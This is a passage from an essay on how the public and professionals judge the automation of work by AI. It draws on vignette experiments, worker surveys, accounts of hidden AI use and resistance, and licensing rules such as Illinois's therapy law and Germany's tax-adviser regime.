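*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) appears at first to report the opposite of what Granulo's team found. Its chapter on work describes ten firms that cut costs and dismiss local staff. A different group of 150 to 200 Americans read each version of a story. In four stories, the replacement was either a machine or temporary foreign workers. In the other six, it was one of five: a branch in a low-income country (offshoring), a foreign contractor (outsourcing), foreign workers on temporary visas, younger workers, or technology.

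In nearly every story, readers approved more of replacing workers with technology than with other people, and were less willing to ban it. Replacement by temporary foreign workers or younger workers provoked the strongest opposition. Offshoring was the least unpopular way of replacing workers with other people, but it was still less acceptable than technology. The questions covered approval, bans and whether the manager had acted rightly, so the answers do not show whether readers were angry.

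Observers in Granulo and colleagues' study preferred that workers be replaced by other people, while those in Hidalgo's study preferred robots. The difference probably lies in how the studies described the human replacements. Granulo and colleagues described new staff without suggesting that they were foreign or young. Hidalgo's team told readers that the firm was cutting costs and named a group, foreign or younger workers, that readers would assume to be paid less. Hidalgo's book suggests that readers found it more exploitative to profit from lower wages than from a better machine. It also suggests hostility to foreigners and a sense that machines are progress and can't be stopped. Hostility to foreigners cannot fully explain the result, because the younger workers were presumably as American as the people they replaced.

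American policy made the same distinction, since Trade Adjustment Assistance left out workers replaced by robots.

An experiment by Colombe Ladreit helps explain why few voters complained. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (2022), Ladreit had some Americans read a story about automation, then compared their policy views with other people's. The story did not increase support for government intervention. Respondents did not think automation was especially unfair to workers, and thought firms were justified in automating. The paper dates from December 2022, so its respondents had almost certainly not encountered ChatGPT.

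Even so, people do not necessarily expect automation to turn out well. A later study by Granulo with researchers from Munich and Vienna used survey answers from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of those countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy*. People can believe this and still think that a particular firm is within its rights to automate, much as Ricardo came to believe that machines could injure workers but did not want them banned.

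### The same layoff, a different worker

Hidalgo's six longer stories cover a wide range of jobs. A law firm replaces clerical staff, a software firm replaces the people who do routine maintenance on its programs, a hospital replaces the staff who read X-rays, a film studio replaces animators, and a finance company replaces fund managers. The sixth story is about a manufacturer. Hidalgo and colleagues describe the results as quite consistent across the stories. Readers preferred a robot in the factory to cheaper factory workers, and AI software in the film studio to cheaper animators.

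The exception among the ten was a school that brought in robot teachers. Readers strongly disliked this, and disliked foreign teachers just as much. Because teachers work with children, this agrees with what Friis and Riley found about childcare four years later. It was also an early sign that the public cares more about whom a job serves than about whether the work is manual or mental.

Still, the stories were designed to compare what replaced the worker, not to compare occupations. A fund manager earns far more than a factory worker, and readers may have taken the X-ray story to be about the quality of diagnosis. Werfel, Witko and Heinrich also varied only the replacement in *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*. They told a national sample of Americans about a worker who had lost a job to technology, a foreign worker or a domestic one, and asked how much the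 displaced worker was to blame and whether he deserved unemployment benefit.

To test whether the public applies a double standard to the automation of manual and skilled mental work, an experiment would need to vary only the occupation. Everyone would read that a firm had dismissed 200 people because AI now did their work better and more cheaply. Half would read that the workers were welders and half that they were copywriters, with the same pay, years of training and chance of finding another job. If readers condemned one firm more than the other, only the kind of work could explain the difference. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, but it is hard to find one.

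The closest available evidence concerns education rather than occupation. Diessner, Hope and colleagues (2026, forthcoming in Public Opinion Quarterly) surveyed a representative sample of 3,916 Americans. The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which participants judged invented people. The researchers varied these people's characteristics at random to isolate the effect of each one. Participants were less willing to give welfare support to people with a university education than to people without one.

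On this evidence the public is, if anything, harder on graduates. But willingness to pay benefits is only one part of a moral response. A taxpayer may think a dismissed copywriter can look after herself better than a dismissed welder can, and still think the firm treated both equally badly. A degree is also a poor guide to someone's work, since many graduates drive delivery vans.

Some evidence suggests that prestige affects these judgements, though it concerns the prestige of organisations, not occupations. In *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Schenk, Müller and Keiser, 2024), 578 people rated how morally acceptable it was for a person, a computer program or AI to do a task such as diagnosing cancer. They found AI less acceptable than a person, but more acceptable in a high-status organisation than in a low-status one. Giving the machine a human-like description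 or a gender made no difference, and neither did calling it a computer program instead of AI.

If a famous hospital gets more moral credit than an obscure one for using the same machine, a famous profession might get more sympathy than an obscure one for losing work to a machine. Schenk and colleagues did not test this, but their result suggests that old rankings of professions could still influence people who would never say aloud that a mathematician's job matters more than a machinist's. C. P. Snow remembered one such ranking from Cambridge, with pure scientists at the top and engineers some way below.

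## How professionals respond to the automation of their own work

By 2026 white-collar workers were more likely than manual and service workers to think AI was likely to take their jobs. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, which More in Common ran in June and July 2026. Pollsters asked people with jobs how likely AI was to replace them within ten years. Among white-collar workers, 40 per cent said this was certain, very likely or somewhat likely, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers.

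Not all of these people expect to lose their jobs, because someone who sees a one-in-three chance may well answer "somewhat likely". The white-collar group also includes people outside knowledge work, such as sales staff and farm owners. The Indian respondents answered online, and 84 per cent of them did white-collar work. They were more worried about automation than people in the other countries, and they made up about 29 per cent of the white-collar group but only about 15 per cent of the manual one, which widens the gap between the two groups. The effect is probably small. Even if Indians were 30 points more likely than everyone else to feel threatened, their larger share of the white-collar group would explain only about 4 points of the nearly 12-point gap.

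Google DeepMind, which builds AI, supported the survey and employs Julian Jacobs. It had little to gain from a finding that office workers fear its products.

An earlier survey found almost no difference between the two kinds of worker. For *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, over half of them American, in January 2024. Amazon, which uses many robots in its warehouses, sponsored the survey, but MIT researchers designed the questions. Workers said whether automation and new technology were good or bad for several aspects of their work. The table shows the percentage who saw a benefit to their job security minus the percentage who saw harm.

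| What the worker often does | Office jobs | Physical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither routine tasks nor complex problem-solving | +5 | +2 |
| Routine tasks only | −5 | −6 |
| Complex problem-solving only | +9 | +12 |
| Both | +25 | +21.5 |

Office and physical workers who did similar tasks gave similar answers, and people with routine jobs were pessimistic in both groups. People who did a lot of both office and physical work were optimistic, which is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that some people give a high score to every question.

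We can't conclude from these two surveys that office workers changed their minds between 2024 and 2026, because the pollsters asked different questions in mostly different countries, and the earlier questions covered robots as well as AI. Gallup's repeated question about obsolete jobs is better evidence of a change.

### What people would lose besides pay

Mathematicians and programmers who grieve over AI say they are losing more than an income. Jacobs tested how many workers value their jobs for more than the pay. His pollsters offered each worker a hypothetical guaranteed income in return for quitting, starting at 60 per cent of the worker's salary and rising in steps to 120 per cent. About three-quarters said they would leave for their full salary or less. One in five refused even 120 per cent, with similar shares among white-collar workers (21 per cent) and manual and service workers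 (17 per cent).

He also sorted people by what mattered most to them at work. The largest group, a third, cared most about the work itself, meaning its purpose, what they learned from it or what it contributed to society. This was true of 38 per cent of professionals and 33 per cent of craft workers. Only 26 per cent cared most about pay and benefits.

That last figure is probably too low. Nearly a third of the people he classified gave two or three motives the same top score, and his rule for breaking ties often moved people who rated pay as highly as something else into the other group. But he applied the rule to craft workers and professionals alike, so it is unlikely to explain why they look so similar. People also might not act on what they tell pollsters about imaginary incomes. Even so, this is the best available evidence on whether mental work means more to the people who do it than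 manual work does, and the difference is small.

### Which tasks people would hand over

Most professionals would like a machine to take over some parts of their job. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. One task for credit analysts, for instance, was studying a borrower's accounts to judge the risk of a loan. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do the task, assuming it could do it completely, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

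For 46 per cent of the tasks, the average answer was above 3. Only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. The Stanford University researchers covered only tasks that people can do on a computer, so the results don't apply to manual trades such as cabinetmaking.

In 69 per cent of the answers that were at least moderately favourable, workers said that automation would free their time for more valuable work. This assumes that the employer has more valuable work to give them and would not prefer a smaller staff. The question encouraged this assumption by asking about AI doing a task "for you". A knitter in the imaginary stocking workshop would also have welcomed a frame that doubled his speed if he had been sure of being one of the five who kept their jobs.

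The workers also talked about AI in recorded interviews, and 28 per cent expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of that group, 45 per cent distrusted the accuracy or ability of AI, 23 per cent feared that it would replace them, and 16 per cent felt that it lacked a human quality. Only about 6 per cent of all the workers raised the fear of replacement, but the interviewer had asked how they imagined using AI, not what worried them about it. Distrust of accuracy depends on how well AI performs, and AI systems have improved a great deal since the spring of 2025, so this part of the findings is probably out of date.

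Workers' wishes do not strongly influence which tasks software firms try to automate. Shao and colleagues matched companies backed by Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up investor, with the tasks their products addressed. In 41 per cent of the matches, workers had shown little wish to automate the task. This is unsurprising, since employers, not workers, usually buy the software.

A more worrying possibility is that AI is best suited to the parts of the job that people like. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer tasks on, for example, whether the task made them happy and whether they were free to decide how to do it. To cover the whole economy, they had the language model GPT-4o rate 10,131 tasks as if it were a worker. They then used an index based on patents to compare tasks that were likely to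 be exposed to AI with tasks that were not.

The exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom. The less exposed ones involved more emotional awareness, personal contact and relationships. The model's simulated ratings are a weak point because they typically differed from the human workers' ratings by about one point on a five-point scale. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the human ratings alone. The results for happiness and freedom held up, but the most striking one, for creativity, did not.

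Anil Dash has said that AI takes the soulful parts of artists' work and leaves the drudgery. The same may be true of many office jobs, though measures of exposure to AI also count tasks that AI only speeds up. A designer may enjoy layout work more when a program helps her with it, but she will enjoy it less if the program draws the layout and she checks it.

Many professionals expect that second outcome. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) described a test in which an AI program interviewed 1,250 professionals. The Decoder reports that 1,000 came from a range of industries, 125 were scientists and 125 did creative work, and that each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes. According to AIGazine, 86 per cent of the 1,000 said AI saved them time, 65 per cent were satisfied with it, 55 per cent were anxious and 48 per cent expected their role to shift towards supervising AI.

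Anthropic sells Claude, the model that conducted the interviews and helped analyse the answers. People who hate AI are unlikely to spend 15 minutes being interviewed by it, so the satisfaction figure is probably too high. The reported anxiety is more believable, because the sample and the sponsor would both tend to reduce it.

These workers said that 65 per cent of their use of AI was augmentation and 35 per cent automation. Anthropic's logs of conversations with Claude showed 47 per cent augmentation and 49 per cent automation. AIGazine takes the gap to mean that people don't realise how much they hand over to AI. That may be right, but the logs cover Claude's users in general. They also miss work done outside the conversation, and someone who asks for a complete draft may rewrite it afterwards.

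Some AI users worry about what they lose by handing work over. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. One of them, an Israeli lawyer who used AI to review contracts, said "Thinking was the last frontier" and feared losing the ability to read unaided.

### Why other people's jobs look easier

People tend to think that machines will do other people's work before their own. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, about two-thirds of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work then done by people within fifty years, but 80 per cent of workers expected their own jobs to still exist in much the same form.

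The simplest explanation for why professionals see other people's work as easier to automate than their own is that they know the exceptions in their own work. An accountant knows about the client who brings in a shoebox of receipts and the one who is hiding a divorce, but sees only the finished product of an architect's work. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) attributes predictions of fully automated office work to this kind of ignorance about other people's jobs. Wishful thinking would produce the same pattern, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

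For *Beliefs about Bots*, a publicly funded experiment, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) emailed everyone on Germany's register of tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 and analysed answers from 1,736 of them. The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four jobs a computer could do. A randomly chosen three-quarters of them then saw some or all of the estimates from the research institute of Germany's employment agency, which were 100 per cent for tax clerks, 80 per cent for certified tax assistants, 62 per cent for tax advisers and 57 per cent for auditors.

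Tax advisers who saw all four estimates raised their own by 13 points for clerks and 12 for assistants, but only 9 for tax advisers. They were readier to believe that a computer could do the clerk's job than theirs. Vanity is not the whole explanation, because they had been too sceptical about every job at the start, when 99 per cent underestimated the figure for clerks and 98 per cent the figure for advisers. They may even have been right to change their minds less about the work they knew best, since the official figure counts each core task equally, and the tasks that remain may be the ones that clients pay for.

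### Using AI without telling anyone

Many professionals use AI without disclosing it. In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 57 per cent of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its work as their own. That figure covers both people who polished an email and people who handed in an entire report. KPMG sells advice on controlling how staff use AI, so it benefits from an alarming figure, but the university's involvement makes the survey more credible than most.

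A 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries helps to explain the secrecy. Of those who used AI at work, 52 per cent were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and 53 per cent worried that using it for such tasks made them look replaceable. Microsoft has an interest in these findings, because secret use of other companies' products is a good argument for employers to buy Microsoft's AI for their staff. The figures are also more than two years old, and admitting to AI use has probably become easier since.

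The fear of being judged is reasonable. In 2025 Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University published four experiments with more than 4,000 people. Participants expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent if they used AI, and other participants did judge AI users this way, more harshly than people who had help from other sources. Companies that sell AI had no commercial interest in this result. In Anthropic's interviews, 69 per cent of the general workers also mentioned social pressure around AI.

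Professionals also have an economic reason to hide their use of AI. Suppose an analyst is expected to write one report in an eight-hour day and AI lets her finish in five hours. If she tells her manager, he may ask for 60 per cent more reports at the same pay, whereas keeping quiet gains her three hours a day. She keeps the savings that would otherwise go to her employer, much as a knitter who secretly owned a faster frame could have gone home early. Her colleagues gain nothing, and her advantage lasts only until everyone's output rises and the employer notices.

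### Refusal and sabotage

Open refusal is most common where professionals object on principle, as many illustrators and some mathematicians do. Dislike of AI at work also seems to be spreading. *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (Merchant, 2026) cites a report by Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, which found that workers were becoming steadily more negative about AI. Merchant thinks AI has so far replaced far fewer workers than its makers forecast and is "mostly making them miserable". Glassdoor attracts people with complaints, but it always has, so a worsening trend there is better evidence than the number of complaints at any one time.

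Claims about sabotage should be discounted much more heavily. The best known comes from Writer, a company that sells AI tools to large businesses. In March 2025 it surveyed 1,600 American knowledge workers, half of them executives, and reported that 31 per cent of employees, and 41 per cent of younger ones, were sabotaging their company's AI strategy. But Writer's example of sabotage was refusing to use AI tools or their output. An accountant who ignores the company chatbot has not damaged anything, just as a cropper was not a Luddite merely for declining to work a shearing frame. Writer's customers are executives who want to know why their AI projects are disappointing, and they would rather hear that their staff are sabotaging the projects than that the product is not much use to the staff.

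Kyndryl, which sells computing services to companies, reported in the same year that 45 per cent of chief executives thought most of their employees were resistant or openly hostile to AI. This figure reflects the executives' impressions rather than the employees' own accounts.

Neither poll counted damaged systems. Some workers surely do feed a program bad data or mark its good answers as wrong, and they would have good reason to hide it from a pollster. We can't say whether they are one worker in ten or one in a thousand on this evidence. Historians know more about sabotage in 1812 than anyone knows about it now because magistrates could count the broken frames.

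Other opposition is open and organised. The sociologist Alex Hanna helped found the Luddite Lab, which advises workers facing AI in their workplaces. Merchant also reports that in September 2026 union leaders in California were pressing Governor Gavin Newsom to approve bills protecting workers from surveillance and exploitation.

Merchant and other defenders of the Luddites think that workers mainly want control over how an employer uses a machine. An experiment within the MIT survey gives this only weak support. Armstrong and colleagues told everyone about an imaginary new technology called Alpha. They promised one group a say in how to use it, promised another a bonus if it made them more productive, and promised a third nothing. The promise of a say did not change how people thought Alpha would affect their jobs. The promise of a bonus made them slightly more hopeful, by 0.05 on a five-point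 scale. But a promise of input in a questionnaire is much weaker than the power that the screenwriters and dockworkers won by striking, and people may have expected their employer to ignore the input.

### Licences as a defence

Doctors, lawyers and therapists have a defence that programmers and illustrators lack, because the law already forbids unlicensed people from doing their work. They can ask the state to apply that rule to machines, so they don't need to strike or refuse to use them.

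Illinois restricted the use of AI in therapy in August 2025, when Governor J. B. Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act allows only a licensed professional to provide therapy or advertise it to the public, including over the internet. The professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, talk to clients as a therapist would, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent before using it on a recorded or transcribed session. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

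Therapists in Illinois won legal limits on the automation of their work, which the croppers had failed to get. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, many of whose members are therapists, supported the new law.

The case for protecting patients is strong. People who seek therapy are often in distress and can't easily judge the advice they get, and a bad answer to someone who is suicidal can be fatal. Therapists can lose their licences for harming a client, a penalty that doesn't apply to programs. Most Americans would probably agree with the act, since people in Friis and Riley's survey rated marriage and family therapy among the occupations it would be most repugnant to automate.

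But the Illinois act contains no test of how well a program works. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of their therapy chatbot, Therabot, with 210 adults. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average in those who used it, much more than in those still waiting for access. The trial shows that such a program can help people who would otherwise get no treatment, and many Americans can't find or afford a therapist. It does not show that Therabot could safely replace a therapist, because it didn't compare the two and staff watched for dangerous messages. A company that offered Therabot to the public in Illinois as therapy, without a licensed professional conducting the treatment, would be breaking the law however good the results were.

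Supporters of the Illinois act mostly object to how well the programs perform, but the act works like an objection on principle. If its only purpose were to protect patients, one would expect it to include a way for programs to be tested and approved, as new drugs are. But a law written mainly to protect therapists' incomes would be unlikely to exempt self-help material, which seems to include general chatbots that don't call themselves therapists. Concern for patients therefore better explains why Illinois passed the act. Its effect on therapists' incomes will grow if the programs improve and the act stays the same.

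Consumer law can sometimes protect clients without reserving the work for a profession. In January 2023 Joshua Browder, whose company DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", planned to have an AI program feed arguments to a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. He called it off, saying that state bar officials had threatened him with jail. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay because the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The bar officials' threat would have stopped the program even if it worked well, whereas the commission objected only to the untested claim.

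States can also loosen these rules. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew some routine prescriptions, with doctors checking the first renewals for each type of drug.

Both manual and mental occupations can require licences. Electricians, plumbers and barbers need them in much of the United States, where more than a quarter of workers need one for their job. A White House report in 2015 found that licensing raised prices by between 3 and 16 per cent and that many studies had found no improvement in quality. Licensing would present the same kind of obstacle to a robot electrician as to a robot therapist. Weavers, typists, illustrators and programmers never had such protection.

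### The German tax advisers

AI can already do much of the work of Germany's tax advisers, but the law requires a licensed adviser for many filings, including the accounts of limited companies. A government schedule fixes the fees for many standard services, so an adviser who works faster does not have to charge less.

Brüll and colleagues told tax advisers how much of the work in their field could be automated. This raised the advisers' estimates but had no measurable effect on the hiring or firing they planned over the next three years, or on the vacancies their firms advertised. Asked why they still wanted clerks whose tasks a computer could do, advisers often replied that tax was a "people's business", in which clients want explanations and someone to sort out their receipts.

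Advisers in the control group, who saw no official figures, planned to dismiss staff equal to 23 per cent of their workforce and to hire staff equal to 14 per cent. In a firm of nine people, the median size, that would mean losing two and gaining one. These percentages vary widely in very small firms, and planned dismissals may never happen, because vacancies for clerks outnumber unemployed clerks by more than three to one. In the experiment, news about automation did not change these plans, but the advisers may still have wanted to shrink their firms.

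The news raised the professionals' forecast of profit growth by 2.6 percentage points and their forecast of wage growth by 0.3. It also made them more likely to see automation as an opportunity, a view that about 72 per cent of the control group already held. They can see it that way because most are self-employed, and the licence and the fee schedule let them keep much of the savings from automation.

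In Germany, a licence protects tax advisers' firms from software companies that might take their clients, but it does not stop advisers from replacing their clerks with software. A tax clerk serves an apprenticeship of about three years, and the employment agency's institute rated the job as 100 per cent automatable.
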